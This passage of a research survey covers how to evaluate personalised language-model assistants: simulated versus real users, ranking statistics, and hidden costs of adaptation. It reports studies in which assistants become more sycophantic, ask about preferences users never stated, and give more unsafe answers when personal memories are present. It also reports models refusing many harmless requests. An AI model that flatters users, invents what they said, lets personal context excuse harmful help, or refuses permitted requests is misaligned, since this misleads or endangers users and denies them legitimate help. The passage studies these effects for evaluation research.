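Adapting more often doesn't guarantee better results. CollabLLM adapted more often than CAPE on mathematics but achieved only 26% of the possible improvement over a generic answer, because it asked about general topics such as the user's background. The reinforcement-learning model asked every user the same mathematics questions and still achieved 76%.

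The measure can also count randomness as adaptation. A method that picks each question at random from the 15 available would rarely pick the same next question for two users, so its adaptivity would be 91% to 93% even though it ignores every answer. On mathematics and social reasoning, CAPE chooses partly at random, which may account for some of its 39% and 62% adaptivity. The tester should therefore also measure how often the next question differs when both users give the same answer, and compare that rate with the adaptivity.

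Choosing questions well made little difference in this study. When CAPE chose questions at random but drew the same kind of inferences from the answers, its average score was only 0.01 lower on a scale from 1 to 5, well within the variation between trials. Most of its advantage came from using correlations between preferences. For this set of questions, a fixed random selection of answers would have given nearly the same result as the interactive test. That may not hold when a method can ask any question or has to find one rare preference quickly.

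### PRISM-X with simulated participants

All these results depend on simulated users. PRISM-X, the trial in which 530 people compared four systems, offers a direct check on such users, because Kirk and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4o playing each participant. They gave GPT-4o the person's demographic details, self-described values and written instructions for an ideal assistant. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the participant's real conversations with the four systems. In the other, it received only the topic instructions, held its own conversations with the systems and ranked those.

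The simulated participants came close to the overall human result. The correlation between the systems' estimated popularity with people and with simulated users was 0.99 when GPT-4o judged the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. But these correlations rest on only four systems, two of which were clearly more popular than the others. When GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it also ranked pooled tuning above personalised tuning, whereas people slightly favoured personalised tuning. This was the most important difference to measure in the trial.

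Predictions for individuals were much worse. This table compares the predictions with each participant's own ranking. The first row shows how well participants' ratings agreed with their own rankings.

| Source of the second ranking | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, judging the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
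| GPT-4o, judging its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |

Always naming the personalised model as the favourite would be right about a third of the time, by a rough calculation from the odds of first place. The simulator that held its own conversations did no better than this rule, which uses no information about the person.

A simulator can reproduce a population's overall preferences while often mispredicting what individuals prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer method P to method Q, and a simulator picks P for a randomly chosen 60% of all the people. It reproduces the overall result exactly, but its picks match individuals' preferences only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time on average.

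The simulators also had a strong position bias. Kirk and colleagues showed the four systems in random order, so each position should have received about 25% of first places. With people, the shares ranged from 23% to 29%. GPT-4o gave 34% of first places to the first position and 15% to the last when it judged real conversations, and 45% and 7% when it judged conversations it had held itself. Randomising the order prevents this bias from favouring one system on average, but the bias still makes each individual ranking less reliable. In a fixed order, it would be larger than any difference between the systems.

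### Simulated users make conversations easier

When a system talks with a simulated user, the simulator's behaviour affects what the system learns and how hard the task is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. People and simulators played the same customers in 165 tasks, and the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, served them all.

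Zhou and colleagues combine six measures into an index, from 0 to 100, of how closely simulated users match real ones. Four describe how users communicate, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares users' ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, stronger general models were not reliably better simulators.

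The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant information at once, stay polite and accept mistakes calmly. When simulating a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and hardly ever wrote a short message. The participants were playing assigned roles, so the study shows how people communicate with an agent but provides little evidence on whether a simulator can predict their personal tastes.

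*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun et al., 2026) compares about 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, across 16 subject areas, with conversations in which seven simulators attempted the same tasks. The six prompt-based simulators wrote at least twice as many words as the real users, gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves. GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users.

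Personas made simulators less realistic in the personal information they disclosed, which matters especially for personalisation. Liu and colleagues compared how often different kinds of personal information appeared in real and simulated messages, using a distance that is 0 when the frequencies are identical. Giving GPT-5.2 a persona that fitted the task raised its distance from 58 to 92, and the other two prompted models showed similar increases. In PRISM-X, too, simulated users repeated details from their profiles much more often than the real people those profiles described. If a simulated user volunteers the answers, a method that asks poor questions will learn almost as much as one that asks good ones, which makes the test much less useful for measuring questioning skill.

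Training a simulator on people's messages can help. UserLM, which learned to write like the users in a large collection of real chats, came closest to real behaviour on most of the measures used by Liu and colleagues, although it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the same collection. On τ-bench, where it had to follow a detailed role, its index was only 62.0, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator that works well for open conversation can therefore be a poor choice for a test in which the simulated user has to follow a hidden profile precisely.

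Correcting one behaviour can make others worse. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5 mini's prompt to address the differences they had found. Some of its behaviours became more human, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The systems under test also behave differently with simulated users than with people. In PRISM-X, their replies to simulated users were more sycophantic, specific and opinionated. When a real user became more flattering, the system's next reply tended to become more flattering too, but when a simulated user did, the next reply tended to become less flattering. Such differences can accumulate, so a long simulated conversation may be less realistic than a short one.

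### Profiles drawn from real conversations

The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on mathematics problems or wrote documents with one of nine language models. GPT-4o then described each user's behaviour, such as message length and how they gave feedback, and played that user in new conversations. A separate GPT-4o judge rated the assistants.

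Profiles raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one. Each correlation covers 27 group averages, one for each combination of assistant and type of task, so the 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.89. Some assistants were also much weaker than others, which makes it easier to rank them broadly correctly.

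GPT-4o wrote each profile after reading the real conversation that the simulation was meant to reproduce. A tester who wants to predict how a new user will react has no such conversation. The averages also hide how much people differ. Among pairs of people who wrote about the same topic, 78.5% rated the interaction differently, and 42% differed by more than one point out of ten. Dou and colleagues focus on group averages because these smooth out such differences, but a personalised method is supposed to learn them.

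### When the simulator, judge and system share a mistake

Suppose the systems under test, the simulated users and the judge are all built on similar language models that treat every nurse as wanting clinical detail, when 70% of real nurses do. A system that gives this detail without asking satisfies every simulated nurse but only 70% of real ones. A system that asks first and misunderstands 5% of the answers satisfies 95% of both groups. The first system therefore scores 5 points higher than the second in simulation but would score 25 points lower with real nurses.

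Studies often use the same model in several roles. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o for both the agents and the household users. In the CAPE study, GPT-4.1 wrote the final responses and judged them. Dou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the profiles, play the users and rate the assistants.

Dou and colleagues tested five language models for one form of this problem and found no sign that they gave higher ratings to assistants based on the same model. But even without this bias, a judge can make the same mistakes about users as an assistant based on the same model.

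Liang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. The four agents stayed in the same order in all four tests, but the gaps between them changed. In the first household test, the agent with both kinds of feedback led the agent with only corrections by 7.2 points, up from 2.6. In the first shopping test, its lead shrank from 2.4 points to 0.2. Both simulators are OpenAI models, so the stable order is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

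Training a method with a simulated user can create errors that a test with the same simulator will miss. Bose and colleagues trained one questioning model with a cooperative simulated user that elaborated on its answers. The model began to ask questions that opened with "You mentioned" followed by a preference the user had never expressed. These questions would probably confuse a real person, but the simulated user answered them without objecting, so training did not discourage them. The main experiments used a passive simulated user that gave short answers and volunteered nothing.

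### Which claims simulated tests support

Simulated tests are most useful for finding large differences between methods. In PRISM-X, both versions of the simulation ranked the two tuned models above the generic one and put personalised prompting last, as people had. Simulated tests can also reveal faults that don't depend on realistic conversation. For example, an agent that never checks whether its notes are still correct will fail any user whose preferences change, real or simulated.

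Absolute scores from simulated users do not hold for real users, as the success rates on τ-bench show. Small gaps between methods are also unreliable, and even a moderate lead can reverse if the methods differ in how well they handle difficult users. Suppose method X completes 80% of tasks when the user gives full information and 50% otherwise, while method Y completes 75% and 65%. If simulated users give full information in 90% of tasks, X leads by 77% to 74%. If real users do so in only 40% of tasks, Y leads by 69% to 62%.

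A simulated test can't establish that a method suits a particular person. If a simulated version of Ana prefers P's assistant, the result shows how GPT-4o plays someone with Ana's profile. In PRISM-X, simulated users that held their own conversations picked the real person's favourite only about a third of the time.

### Safeguards

A simulated user is part of the measuring instrument, so it should stay the same throughout a comparison. Because companies update and withdraw models, the tester should record the exact model version, prompt and sampling settings, and preferably use a model with public weights that others can keep. If the simulator has to change, the tester needs to rerun the older methods with the new simulator.

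Evaluators should also run each method with each simulated user several times, using different random seeds, because an early difference in wording can change the rest of a conversation. Seeds are the numbers that determine a model's random choices. Repetition reduces this noise, but it can't replace testing more users or remove a bias that every run shares.

Using several simulators helps with that, as long as their errors differ. If each simulator's estimate of the gap between two methods has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two simulators have correlation ρ, the average of n simulators has an error with standard deviation

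σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With σ = 10 points and ρ = 0.5, five simulators reduce the error from 10 points to 7.7, and adding more cannot bring it below 7.1. Models from different companies are therefore more useful than several versions of one model. The tester should also vary the users' behaviour, so that some give short answers and some change their minds. A method that asks no questions is a useful control. If it still learns most of the profile, the simulated users are revealing too much.

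None of these steps shows whether the simulators resemble people. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators and then repeating a smaller part with people, covering every subject area and both easy and hard tasks. The tester should check the simulator against different human conversations from those used to improve it.

The human subsample can also correct the simulated result. Suppose P leads Q by 8 points across 2,000 simulated users. A hundred real people then try both methods and prefer P by 3 points on average, while simulations of the same hundred people give P a 7-point lead. The simulators overstated the lead by 4 points in this group, so the corrected estimate is 8 − 4 = 4 points.

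The number of participants this saves depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals. If a person's real and simulated gaps have correlation ρ, and simulated conversations are plentiful, the best possible correction reduces the number of people needed by a fraction ρ². That is a reduction of 49% at a correlation of 0.7 and 4% at 0.2. The values in PRISM-X, 0.11 and 0.22, are for Kendall's τ, which is a different statistic, but they suggest that the saving would be small.

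The number of people needed for the human check therefore depends mainly on the size of the claimed lead. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 40 points, about 30 people give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point lead. The same chance of detecting a 2-point lead would take about 3,100 people, or about 3,000 with a simulator whose correlation is 0.2.

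## From individual scores to a ranking of methods

Once every method has a score for every user, the tester has to combine these scores into a ranking. Most studies average them. An average works well if most users would rank the methods in the same order, so it matters how much their rankings differ.

### Individual rankings on Arena

Gârbacea and colleagues studied this for models that don't adapt to individual users. They took the 115 people with at least 25 votes in the 2023 Arena data and ranked the 20 models separately from each person's votes. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each personal ranking and the ranking from everybody's votes, leaving out models that the person had never compared. They did this once with the Bradley-Terry model and once with Elo ratings.

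| | Bradley-Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation with the overall ranking | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation across users | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 9.6% | 42.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users who want to choose a model. They trust the Bradley-Terry result more than the Elo result, and suggest that Elo smooths personal ratings towards the aggregate, which hides disagreement.

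The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. The average user cast about 59 votes, each comparing two of the 20 models, so each model appeared about six times. A win rate from six comparisons has a standard error of about √(0.25/6), or 20 percentage points. Two models with true win rates of 60% and 50% would be ranked in the wrong order roughly a third of the time.

Low correlations would therefore appear even if all 115 people shared the same ranking. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of s and the noise has a standard deviation of e, one person's measured win rates should correlate with the true ones at about s / √(s² + e²). With e at 20 points, this is 0.45 if s is 10 points and 0.60 if s is 15. For someone with 25 votes, e is about 32 points, and the correlation is 0.43 even if s is 15. Noise alone could account for most or all of the shortfall in the Elo result,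 so we can't tell from these correlations whether people also disagree.

### Why Elo and Bradley-Terry give different answers

The Bradley-Terry mean of 0.04 needs another explanation, because both systems used the same votes. If Elo ratings correlate moderately with the overall ranking, the votes must contain some information about that ranking. Smoothing can't have added this information, because each person's Elo ratings start at 1,000 for every model and use only that person's votes. Smoothing therefore pulls the models' ratings towards each other, not towards the overall ranking.

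After each comparison, Elo adds K(1 − E) points to the winner's rating and subtracts the same number from the loser's, where E is the winner's probability of winning implied by the old ratings. Gârbacea and colleagues set K to 32, so a win between equals moves each rating by 16 points, and a few votes can't move a model far from 1,000. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) describe each update as a small step towards a Bradley-Terry fit. In their tests, simple ratings like this often predicted games better than more flexible systems, especially when each player had few games.

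A Bradley-Terry fit has no starting value to limit how far ratings move, so if a model wins all its comparisons, its best-fitting rating is infinite. According to *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023), finite ratings exist only if a chain of victories leads from every competitor to every other. Someone with 25 votes sees each model two or three times. A model of average strength has a 50% chance of winning all or losing all of its comparisons if there are two, and a 25% chance if there are three.

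Suppose one model won both of its comparisons and another won five out of six, all against opponents rated 1,000:

| Record | Elo | Bradley-Terry, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 wins in 2 | 1,031 | Infinite |
| 5 wins in 6 | 1,054 to 1,060 | 1,280 |

Elo ranks the model with more evidence above the one with two possibly lucky wins, and Bradley-Terry does the reverse. When several ratings are infinite, the software returns large numbers whose order may be arbitrary. This probably explains part of the gap between 0.43 and 0.04. But Bradley-Terry's 0.04 is so low that there may also be an error in the fit or in matching ratings to models.

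Another problem is that Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. In a simulation in *Elo Uncovered* (2023), with K at 16, the best model scored 1,651 with one order of the games but averaged 1,585 over 100 orders. A Bradley-Terry fit with a prior, which pulls ratings towards a common value when there is little evidence, avoids both problems.

### Two checks for real disagreement

Gârbacea and colleagues report neither of two checks that could separate disagreement from noise. One is split-half reliability, in which the tester randomly divides each person's votes into halves, ranks the models from each half and correlates the two rankings. Averaging the correlation over many random splits gives r, and the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), estimates the reliability of a ranking from all the votes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot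 answers, does this with 100 splits. If r were 0.10 for the Arena users, the reliability would be 0.18, and a person's measured ranking would correlate at only about √0.18 = 0.43 with their true ranking.

A ranking can fail to replicate even within one dataset. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) ranked 40 language-model judges on each half of a dataset and found almost no correlation between the two rankings. The judges' scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 degrees on the study's scale, but the uncertainty interval for a single judge was 6.3 degrees wide.

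The other check is a simulation in which everybody has the same preferences:

1. Fit one Bradley-Terry model to all users' votes.
2. Keep the pairs that each person actually compared, but draw the winners at random from this shared model.
3. Rank the models for each simulated person with the same software, and compute the mean correlation with the overall ranking.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the results with the real mean.

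The real Elo result is evidence of different tastes if the simulated means are around 0.7, but not if they are around 0.4. The simulation would also reveal a faulty Bradley-Terry fit, which would give low correlations even though all the simulated people agree.

Groups of users provide more votes per ranking than individuals do. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* groups about 89,000 decisive Arena votes by language and task and fits a separate ranking to each group. Model ratings are much more spread out within languages than within random groups, which suggests that people who write in the same language agree more. But some groups have as few as 50 votes on up to 52 models, and the study tests each ranking on the same votes used to fit it, so part of the improvement from separate rankings must be overfitting.

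The study also found that a set of five rankings covers over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking predicts it with enough confidence. The high coverage is weak evidence of five types of people, because any ranking without ties and its exact reverse together predict the winner of every vote.

### Disagreement about models and about methods

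Users can clearly disagree about which model is best without needing different adaptation methods. If half of all users want short answers and half want long ones, they will disagree about the best fixed model, but a method that learns each person's preference could still rank first for all of them.

How well a single ranking of methods fits individual users depends on how much the gap between two methods varies from user to user. In the earlier example of Ana, the standard deviation τ of this gap was 10 points. If Q leads P by 6 points on average and the gaps follow a bell curve, P is still better for 27% of users. If τ were 3 points, P would be better for only 2%, so one ranking would fit nearly everybody.

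### How many users and how many judgements

The same variation between users limits how precisely a test measures the average gap. By the formula from Ana's example, the standard error with N users and n judgements each is √(τ²/N + ν²/(Nn)), where ν is the noise in a single judgement. With τ = 10 points and ν = 50 points, as before, a tester could divide 1,000 judgements in several ways:

| Users | Judgements per user | Standard error of the average gap |
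|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

Going from 10 users to 50 helps a lot, but going on to 100 adds little. For a single person, 20 judgements give a standard error of about 11 points, as they did with PRISM. That error is larger than the standard deviation of the true gaps.

The last row looks best only because the table leaves out the history that each new user has to supply for adaptation. If supplying it takes as much effort as C test judgements, the design that takes the least total effort collects about (ν/τ)√C judgements from each user. This is 50 judgements for a history of 100 pairs and 13 for a history of seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, a tester would need about 690 users with ten judgements each, or 290 with 50 each.

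Ranking methods by votes gives another reason to question each person more than once. Suppose 60% of users find method P's replies better than method Q's by 2 units of Bradley-Terry reward, and the other 40% find Q's better by 4. P wins 88% of the first group's votes and 2% of the second's, or 54% overall, yet the average reward favours Q by 0.4 units. A single vote shows which reply a person prefers but gives little information about how strongly, so P would still rank first if a million people each voted once.

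In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate how many repeated votes are needed to recover the ranking by average reward. Each person compares the same two models d times on the same task. The obvious procedure estimates the reward difference for each person, caps it at the largest possible value and averages over people. The cap biases the result because estimates can fall below the maximum but not above it. As a result, halving the smallest gap the test must detect can quadruple the number of repetitions needed.

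Aiyer and Shao remove most of the bias by changing how wins translate into rewards. If a model wins W of the d comparisons, the usual estimate is the logarithm of W/(d − W), which is infinite after three wins in three. They replace it with H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0, so three wins in three count as 1.83. With this estimate, halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repetitions, and they prove that no procedure can improve on this growth rate. The result assumes that repeated votes are independent, so a tester would need fresh replies each time, with enough variety that people don't repeat their last answer. It also assumes that one unit of reward is worth the same to everybody.

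### Pairs, clusters and mixed-effects models

If both methods answer the same prompts for the same users, the tester should subtract their scores item by item before averaging. As in a within-subject trial, this removes differences in how strict users are, and it does the same for differences in how hard the prompts are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a paired comparison as

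√(SE_P² + SE_Q² − 2r · SE_P · SE_Q),

where r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of items.

Judgements by the same person are not independent, even after this subtraction. If Ana likes P's instance, she will tend to prefer it on many prompts. With 10 users and 100 judgements each, a formula that treats all 1,000 judgements as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, but the correct figure is 3.5. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one from a formula that assumes independence. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing in which typical evaluations reported standard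 errors 40% to 60% too small.

The simplest solution is to compute each user's average gap and treat these averages as the data. A tester can also use the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples, as long as the resampling draws whole users rather than single judgements. Neither method works well with very few users. With five, as in the Reddit TL;DR data that Dong and colleagues used, a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors on each side instead of the usual two.

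Users also share the trained part of each method. If the gap between two methods varies from one training run to the next with a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with one run of each has a standard error of at least 3 points, no matter how many users take part.

A mixed-effects model deals with several such sources of variation at once. For user u and prompt i, it might be

gap = μ + a_u + b_i + noise,

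where μ is the average gap, a_u is how far this user departs from it, and b_i is how far this prompt does. The model estimates μ together with the size of each kind of variation, and it can handle users with different numbers of judgements. Kirk and colleagues analysed the PRISM-X ratings with a model of this type.

Such a model can also improve estimates for individuals by pulling them towards the average. With τ = 10, ν = 50 and 20 judgements, a user's own data get a weight of τ² / (τ² + ν²/20) = 0.44. If the average gap is 2 points and Ana's measured gap is 25, the best estimate of her true gap is 2 + 0.44 × 23, or about 12 points.

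Ranking many methods also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so even if all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% significance level would produce one or two false differences on average. The tester should report methods as tied when the data can't separate them.

### Which summary to rank by

Even perfectly measured scores don't determine the ranking. In this invented example, three methods compete with a pooled baseline, and everyone in a group has the same score:

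| | Pooled baseline | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (75% of users) | 70 | 80 | 73 | 69 |
| Larger minority (20%) | 60 | 58 | 66 | 62 |
| Smaller minority (5%) | 50 | 45 | 51 | 70 |
| **Mean over users** | 67.0 | 73.9 | 70.5 | 67.7 |
| **10th percentile** | 60 | 58 | 66 | 62 |
| **Users worse off than with the baseline** | – | 25% | 0% | 75% |

P has the best mean, Q has the best 10th percentile and harms nobody, and R is best for the smaller minority. The ranking by mean is the reverse of the ranking for that minority.

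**The mean** gives a point the same value whoever receives it, so P's 10-point gain for the majority outweighs its losses for everyone else. It also depends on whether the tester averages over users, which weights everyone equally, or over judgements, which gives heavy users more weight. In the Arena sample, averaging over judgements would give someone with 380 votes 15 times the weight of someone with 25.

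**A lower percentile** gives priority to the people whom a method serves badly. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that tests models on unfamiliar data, uses the 10th percentile of per-user accuracy to score models that predict star ratings from the text of product reviews. This summary does not reflect improvements for most people. In the example, it also does not reflect results for the smaller minority under P and Q, because that group lies below the 10th percentile. Some people may have low scores because they often contradict themselves, so no method could help them much. Using the 10th percentile of users' gains over the pooled baseline, instead of their scores, reduces this problem.

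**The share of users made worse off** reflects the view that a method shouldn't help some people at others' expense. A loss of 1 point counts the same as a loss of 30, which is why R looks so bad on this measure. If only losses of more than 2 points count, R's share falls from 75% to zero and P's from 25% to 5%. *HB-PVI* (2026), which adapts systems for recognising people's activities, sets such a threshold. Its model for predicting who would be harmed did worse than assuming the average rate for everybody, so a developer can't count on identifying those users in advance and leaving them on the generic system.

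Harm can also rise while the mean barely changes, as happened when Liu and colleagues doubled the history records in the prompt from five to ten. *New Metrics to Evaluate the Performance and Fairness of Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) separately reports the share of users who gain and how much the others lose.

**A minority group's own score** lets the group affect the ranking more than its size otherwise would. On Personal-LLM, for example, the method with the best average did badly for the one user who usually disagreed with the majority. The tester has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because some small group will favour almost any method by chance. Scores for small groups are also imprecise. In a test with 200 users, a group of 5% has ten members, and with ten judgements each, the standard error of their average gap is about 6 points, so the tester would have to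 recruit extra members of the group.

Noise averages out of the mean, but it widens the distribution of individual scores and so exaggerates the number of users a method makes worse off. Suppose a method beats the baseline by 10 points on average, with τ = 10 and ν = 50. The true share of users it makes worse off is 16%, but with ten judgements per user, the measured share would be about 30%, and the 10th percentile of the gains would appear to be −14 points instead of −3. Comparisons of percentiles therefore need similar numbers of items per user. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) uses only reviewers with at least 75 reviews. A mixed-effects model can estimate the true spread and correct the summaries for noise.

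### A shortlist instead of one winner

All these summaries assume that a developer must choose one method for everybody. If users can try several, a good shortlist matters more than the order of average scores. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise results may not contain enough information to choose that shortlist. In its example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In every pair, the earlier letter wins 60% of the votes, so Bradley-Terry puts a, b and c on top, even though they are the three worst models for 40% of users. The paper also gives another population with the same pairwise results, in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Only data that link several votes to the same person can distinguish the two populations.

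Their criterion for a fair shortlist is local stability. A list of k models is stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first population, the list a, b, c is not stable because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. The list a, b, f is stable.

Haghtalab and colleagues also give a procedure that builds approximately stable lists from a limited number of votes per user, roughly proportional to k. The proven guarantee is weak, since it allows a share of dissatisfied users of about 16/k, which rules out nothing for lists of 16 or fewer. In experiments based on Arena data, the procedure did much better than this guarantee, and the Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes violated stability. With only a few adaptation methods, a tester could let each user judge all of them and count how many prefer an excluded method to every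 method on the shortlist. However, the analysis assumes that users never contradict themselves, so the tester would need enough judgements from each user to distinguish a real preference from chance.

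## Effects of adaptation that preference scores miss

An adaptation method can win a preference trial and still make the assistant worse, because users may not notice that the reply they prefer contains an invented fact, leaves out an option that would have suited them, or flatters them into a bad decision.

Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, compared two ways of giving a small language model a user's history: a trained add-on for each user, and retrieval of relevant passages. A language-model judge preferred the add-on's text in 59.8% of 750 blind comparisons, although a judge from another company tended to prefer the retrieval system's. Deng then asked about facts that the histories of 50 simulated users didn't mention, such as a peanut allergy. The retrieval system correctly answered that the subject had never come up in 99.0% of cases, compared with 8.7% for the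 add-on. Part of the gap came from the prompt, which told only the retrieval system to answer this way when it found nothing relevant. With the same instruction, the add-on reached 53.3%. The model scored 9.7% without any history, so the add-on had not destroyed an existing ability, but readers could not tell from its appealing style that the ability was missing.

### One fixed suite for every instance

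To find such faults, a tester can run the same items on many adapted instances:

1. Choose safety, reasoning and factual items whose correct answers are the same for everybody.
2. Draw a random sample of users and freeze the instance that each method has produced for them.
3. Run every item on every instance, on the unadapted model and on the pooled baseline.
4. Subtract the unadapted model's scores item by item, then report the average change, the spread across instances and the worst cases.

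The items should pass through the whole system, including any memory search, because a retrieval method gives the model a different prompt for each item.

An average can hide serious damage. If 5% of instances lose 20 points and the others lose nothing, the average falls by only 1 point. A sample of 59 users has a 95% chance of including at least one with a damaged instance. If only 1% of instances are damaged, the same chance requires 299 users. The lowest score also exaggerates the damage, since some instances do badly by chance. Among 50 equally good instances whose scores each have an independent standard error of 2 points, the lowest will be about 4.5 points below the average. The tester should therefore retest the worst instances on new items.

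Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave 13 language models the same questions with no personal information, with a user profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. The memories were related to the question but didn't help answer it. They report accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and exam questions for three of the models, and adding a profile lowered it by up to 4.3%. They reworded the questions in a conversational style that might encourage personalisation, so the loss on ordinary exam questions could be smaller.

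Adaptation can also change a model's reasoning while its answers remain correct or plausible. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, asked four models open-ended questions and assigned each step of the models' written reasoning to a category of values. Remembered user attributes such as age, occupation or disability shifted these values more than meaningless prompt changes did, even when the final answer remained plausible. This shift is not necessarily an error, since the questions have no single right answer, but a test suite that checks only final answers would not detect it.

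### Losses in safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues measured these losses, which they call a "personalization tax", in reward models. They took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. They then tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is agreed. Training on users from P-SOUPS or Personal-LLM lowered performance on the safety and reasoning parts by up to 20%, while training on Reddit TL;DR hardly changed it.

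The users in P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM are simulated, and TL;DR's annotators judged only summaries, so the size of the loss for real people with broader tastes remains unknown. The comparison with the original reward model also doesn't show how much of the loss any further training on the same data would have caused. Adding a comparison with a pooled model trained on an equal amount of data would help to show this.

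These results are for reward models, but what a user reads also depends on the language model. In best-of-N sampling, even if adaptation leads a reward model to score unsafe replies above safe ones, the user won't see an unsafe reply unless the language model generates one.

Memories in the prompt can weaken safety without any training. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, put the same harmful requests to assistants with and without memories of ten fictional users' everyday conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, with the range across five memory systems:

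| Language model | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The memories were harmless, but they can make a dangerous request seem innocent. If the assistant remembers that a user goes hiking, for example, it may assume that a dangerous question about fire is about campfires. When Guo and colleagues added conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, unsafe answers increased mainly for requests on a matching subject, which a longer prompt alone would not explain.

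The effect also differed between users. When the researchers reworded the harmful requests to suit each person, unsafe answers increased most for Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and least for Evan, whose conversations were about daily routines. An average over all ten users would not show that the assistant is least safe for one of the most vulnerable users.

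Reminding GPT-4o mini not to let personal information justify unsafe requests lowered its rate of unsafe responses from 28.7% to 19.6% with one memory system, below its rate without memory. With another system, the reminder also lowered the score for answering questions from memory, from 30.0 to 24.4. A benchmark that reported only one of these effects would be misleading.

### When the safe answer depends on the user

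Some requests have no single safe answer, such as a request for help ordering beer, which is harmless for most adults but can endanger a person with alcohol use disorder. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 1,507 requests that are risky only for users with a particular medical condition or criminal record. The 18 models they tested refused 18.6% of these requests on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%.

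A model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so In and colleagues also presented 429 requests from a healthy adult without a criminal record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 30.5% of these harmless requests. All of these models are now old, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the paired profiles remain a useful design. *PSG-Agent* (2025) applies the same idea to agents in eight areas of life, including finance, medicine and education.

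Such tests depend on contestable judgements about what is good for people. For example, In and colleagues treat helping a person with depression buy margarita ingredients as unsafe, but many people with depression would object to a refusal. They also score replies only as refusing or complying, so they give no credit for a reply that helps and adds a useful warning.

### Too much personal information

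An assistant that remembers a preference also has to recognise when the preference is irrelevant. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) test this in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* with 953 checked items, each of which combines a request with a remembered preference. Depending on the item, the assistant should ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. For instance, if someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, the assistant should not suggest fast tracks.

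| | One irrelevant preference correctly ignored | Three to eight irrelevant preferences all ignored |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 12% |

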